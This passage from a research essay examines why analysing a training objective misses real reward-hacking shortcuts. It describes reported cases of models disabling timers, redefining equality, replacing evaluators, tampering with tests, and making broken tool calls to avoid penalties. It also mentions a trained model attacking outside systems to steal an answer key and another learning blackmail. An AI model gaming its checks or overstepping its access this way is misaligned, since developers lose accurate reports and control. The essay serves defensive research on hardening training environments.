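The optimum of the fine-tuning loss helps explain this difference. When a prompt is deleted, the loss no longer constrains the model's response to it, so the response depends on what the model learned from the other 9,000 or so answers, all still written by Gemini. Replacing the answer trains the model to copy the new one. Kang and colleagues' method of relabeling unfamiliar questions works the same way. However, the formula doesn't explain why the remaining answers lead the model to blackmail. They may contain milder versions of the trait that the filter missed, or they may together suggest a character who would behave that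 way. The experiments did not determine which explanation is correct.

Google DeepMind counted the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting parameters. Later findings by Tang and colleagues weaken that argument. However, the students doubted the date less often than their teacher but blackmailed more often, which still counts against simple copying of the teacher's traits.

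## Which real shortcuts can analysis of the objective not foresee?

Analysis of the objective can miss real shortcuts in several ways. The fine-tuning loss could not explain the blackmail that one model learned from Gemini's answers. A model may also exploit a detail of the training environment that the objective leaves out, or end up with a policy well short of the optimum. Some exploits require more skill than the model has when the auditor examines it.

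### Exploits in the scoring code

The reward for a coding agent is often 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. An auditor can see from this formula that cheating to make the tests pass earns the same reward as solving the problem. But the ways to cheat depend on the test files, the programming language and whatever else is on the machine, and none of that appears in the formula.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, gives three examples from OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor, o3 wrote one that took the correct answer from the running scoring program, returned it, and disabled the function that made the timing accurate. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer was true. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always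 reported a perfect score.

METR had tried its tasks on people and language models beforehand, partly to make them hard to cheat on, but these exploits still worked. When METR evaluated o3 before its release, it found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could see the whole scoring function. Seeing the function may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it and made that easier, though METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder. Because these were tests, o3 earned no reward for cheating, but METR believes it learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded.

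*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports what happened during training. The tasks were to fix real software bugs, and each repaired program had to pass a set of tests. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories, since these might reveal the fix, and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then classified what one of their models did.

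| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, and the Qwen Team suggest that their precautions had made tampering less effective. The comparison can't establish that, because the model may have tampered mostly on problems it couldn't solve. Retrieving an existing solution was associated with a higher pass rate, and it happened in 4% of attempts, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

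Rewards from a language-model judge also have loopholes. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which such a judge checked part of the agent's work. The agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept wrong results. Adding a check on style solved the problem. An auditor could have predicted that fooling the judge would earn reward, but probably not that inserting complex code would fool it.

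Unforeseen shortcuts also occur outside coding. One of the five categories in Dharna and colleagues' collection of surprises is systems that broke out of limits their developers had expected to hold.

In some studies, researchers tell the model about the loophole. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a 2025 study of production training, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows their design with open models. It describes the testing system to the models, either in the prompt or in documents they train on beforehand, and then trains them with GRPO on programming contests. A leaky evaluator sets the reward, and a strict one is used only for auditing. The difference between the two pass rates measures how much of the apparent success came from cheating. Such studies can show how an exploit spreads once a model has been told about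 it, but not whether an auditor would have thought of it.

### Attacking the environment before training

Developers can find many of these exploits by trying to cheat their own scoring. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, tested its scoring programs with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. A submission scores zero if it fails to build, runs fewer tests than expected, or takes too long to grade, so an agent can't pass by stopping the tests from running. Because an agent could copy the expected answers to the public tests into its program, the benchmark also runs altered versions of those tests with answers the agent has never seen.

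Trial runs can turn up exploits that the developers didn't think of. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), the developers let a software-engineering agent work without restrictions in pilot runs and then read the records. Agents had searched the project's history for future changes, downloaded the current version of the project, and looked for the fix on public code-sharing sites. The developers blocked these routes and moved the scoring to a fresh copy of the environment that receives only the agent's changes to the source code. Nothing else the agent does to files, processes or tests can affect the reward, so an auditor has a specific reason to leave arrows from those actions to the reward out of a causal influence diagram.

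A developer who has watched a model cheat may still know only some of the exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese model of that name had downloaded the latest version of a software library to read the repaired file. After seeing this, its developers deleted later changes from the projects' histories and screened the training environments for other exploits. They found many that had not appeared in training and that their cleanup had missed.

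An attacker may miss exploits that the model in training later finds, because the model may become more capable than the attacker. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses exploits found by AI agents to repair a scoring program, and checks that honest solutions still pass. It then tests the repaired program against stronger agents that took no part in the repair, which is a much better test than repeating the original attacks.

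The Qwen Team also kept looking for shortcuts during training. A monitor penalized attempts that matched known patterns of cheating, and a reviewing agent regularly read new attempts and added patterns to the list. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a flagged shortcut was 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the same kind of monitor both penalized shortcuts and measured how often they occurred, so a shortcut it couldn't recognize would count as a pass without a shortcut. METR warns that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat less visibly, and suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the scoring code.

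### Does training produce a model that pursues reward?

The optimal policy an auditor solves for may be one that training never gets close to. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of a robot that puts trash away and gets a reward when a person then presses a button. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the trash being in the can. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, training doesn't strengthen that behavior. The robot might later work out what the button does and still have no reason to press it, because it learned to put trash away.

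If pressing the button earned more reward than cleaning, the optimal policy would press it. Some algorithms provably reach the optimal policy, but only if they explore widely enough, which real systems don't do. Turner argues that a learning process guaranteed to reach the optimal policy would force a person to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the builder-breaker game, disagreed in the comments. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training would tend to select the first approach.

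Much of the dispute depends on how often getting reward differs from doing the intended task during training. Turner points out that if a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Lukas Finnveden replied that small differences are common, since a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Steve Byrnes answered that a small difference may not be decisive, because other features of training can favor a policy that earns a little less reward. Richard Ngo added that a learner may acquire other goals before training comes anywhere near the optimum.

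The essay's scope is also in dispute. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post requesting proofs either way, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Because language models already know about reward from pretraining, he has since dropped his argument that a learner will form other goals before it has any idea of reward.

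*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that provides evidence for parts of both positions. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable, and it learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside companies' systems to steal an answer key, whereas the checkpoint it started from never carried out unauthorized attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. But when a test had no clear grader, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

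So reward can become something like a goal for a model, as Christiano expected. But this happened after training had rewarded a great many exploits, which is how Turner thinks a model would come to pursue reward.

An auditor therefore needs to know whether the starting model ever attempts the exploit. A trial run can help, but a small one can miss a rare exploit. If 1,000 attempts contain no exploit, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a full run of a million attempts would still contain about 3,000 exploits for training to reinforce.

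### Simple policies before better ones

Even when training does end near the optimum, it may pass through quite different policies on the way. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an idealized learner that starts with a spread of possible policies and shifts its weight among them as experience accumulates. After n episodes, it favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of approximately

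n·G + λ·log n.

G is the policy's regret, or how far its average reward falls below the best possible. λ measures complexity, and is lower when more nearby parameter settings do about equally well. Regret matters more relative to complexity as n grows, because n grows faster than log n.

A simple policy can last a long time if it is almost optimal. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 2, while the optimal policy has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 10. The learner switches from the simple policy to the optimal one at about 500 episodes. If the simple policy's regret were only 0.01, the switch would come at about 7,100 episodes.

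Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with a neural network that had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose sharply, as the theory predicted.

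An auditor who had solved for the optimum would have described only the last phase. Stopping training early would have produced an agent that went to the corner. However, the theory describes an idealized learner rather than ordinary gradient training, and results from one small grid are limited evidence that the two behave alike. For a language model, nobody can yet determine the complexity of each possible policy from the objective.

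A short training run helps more here. Developers can save checkpoints and test them on cases where a simple rule and the intended policy produce different actions, such as when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the grid world, the reward favored going to the cheese over going to the corner, but sometimes the reward doesn't distinguish between the intended behavior and the shortcut during training. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with an agent that plays a video game. They rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, and when they moved the coin, it often ran past it. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

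During training, running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. An auditor could have spotted the tie, but the objective did not determine which of the two goals the agent would learn. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the levels would break the tie, since an agent that always ran right could then miss up to 2% of the coins. But the difference is so small that, with the complexities from the earlier example and a regret of 0.02, the idealized learner would keep favoring the simple policy for about 3,200 episodes.

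Language models can have the same ambiguity in their goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a post about their study of o3, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example from a late training checkpoint. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Without that block, a model trying to help the user and one trying to satisfy the grader would both have given an odd number.

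The same reward for the same exploit can produce different behavior depending on the training prompts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a small test bed in which a model solves arithmetic puzzles and can also rewrite the file that checks its answers. In one experiment, the researchers added a note to the training prompts explaining how to use this loophole. When they removed the note after training, two Qwen models almost entirely stopped cheating. The models had apparently learned to cheat when the prompt mentioned the loophole, rather than in general. The reward formula is the same with or without the note, so analyzing the formula can't predict this difference.

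*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that trying to give a model good values before reinforcement learning did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers first gave versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b character training, based on either a set of rules or a set of values, and then trained them on exploitable coding tasks. The experiments included programming problems with tests altered to contradict the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or by writing code for those particular tests.

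A model's good behavior before training is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A better check is to test the trained model where the possible goals call for different behavior and see which one it follows, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. Someone still has to think of the other goal. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect their model's misalignment with ordinary alignment evaluations, because most of those evaluations had no grader for the model to satisfy.

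### Shortcuts that take skill

Some exploits are too difficult for a model at first. When Pan and colleagues tested imperfect rewards in 2022, they also varied the agents' abilities, for example by using larger networks. More capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward, and the change was sometimes abrupt. One traffic simulation rewarded a high average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Beyond a certain network size, the agent learned to block cars waiting to join the highway, which kept the traffic already on it moving fast.

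Comparing scores could have exposed this flaw in advance. If ten cars share the road at 50 miles per hour, the average speed is 50. If nine drive at 60 while one waits at the entrance, the average is 54. But the calculation doesn't show how large a network must be to learn this trick.

A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in cheating. Suppose an exploit requires five steps to succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the exploit in about 3% of attempts. At 70% per step it succeeds 17% of the time, and at 90% it succeeds 59% of the time. If an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, the exploit becomes the better strategy once the model gets each step right more than about 83% of the time. Auditors who assessed the model at 50% per step would correctly conclude that the exploit was the worse strategy, but that would no longer be true later in the same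 run.

Newer reports from developers fit this pattern but measure it less carefully. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model trained partly on tasks in which it had to rebuild a feature that developers had deleted from a working program. As the model improved, its workarounds became more sophisticated. In one case, it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and recovered part of a deleted function's definition. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. A less skilled model might have opened the same files and learned nothing from them. But Cursor doesn't report how often the model cheated, so these examples can't show whether the cheating appeared suddenly.

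The Qwen Team found that without the monitor, the model's rate of honest success fell sharply late in training, while the ordinary pass rate could stay high. The drop may reflect the model's growing skill, but a longer run also gives a model more chances to find an exploit by chance and have it reinforced. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models of different ability after the same amount of training.

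Testing the starting model is useful here if the auditor tells it to cheat. A model that never cheats on its own may still be able to, and direct instructions help show whether it can. The auditor should repeat the test as the model improves. Using a stronger model to attack the environment can also reveal exploits that the current model can't yet carry out.

### Is the audit worth doing anyway?

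An audit may be worthwhile even if it can only reject bad objectives. Approving an objective requires knowledge of the environment, the training method and the model's abilities, but one bad strategy with a high score may be enough to reject it. Turner has doubts about optimal policies but still finds it useful to ask which policies would score well, mostly to think of possible failures. Researchers can then check whether training could plausibly produce them.

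*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two failures at Cursor that an audit could probably have caught. In one, Cursor trained a coding model on its interactions with real users and at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. If a task has a 30% chance of success, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a real attempt averages −0.4. A broken tool call avoids that penalty because the example never reaches training. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Counting those calls as failures fixed the problem.

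In the other case, part of the reward came from the model's edits to users' code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor's engineers hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both calculations take a minute, but the first requires knowing that the software discarded broken calls. Someone who audited only the reward function would have missed that rule because it was in the data pipeline. So an audit has to cover everything that determines whether and how an attempt affects training.

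An audit that rejected every exploitable objective would, like the strict test of Skalse and colleagues, reject nearly all rewards based on code tests. For these rewards, it makes more sense to reject each set-up only until the developers have closed its known loopholes. The broken tool calls were a simpler case because the developers could remove the incentive by changing one rule.
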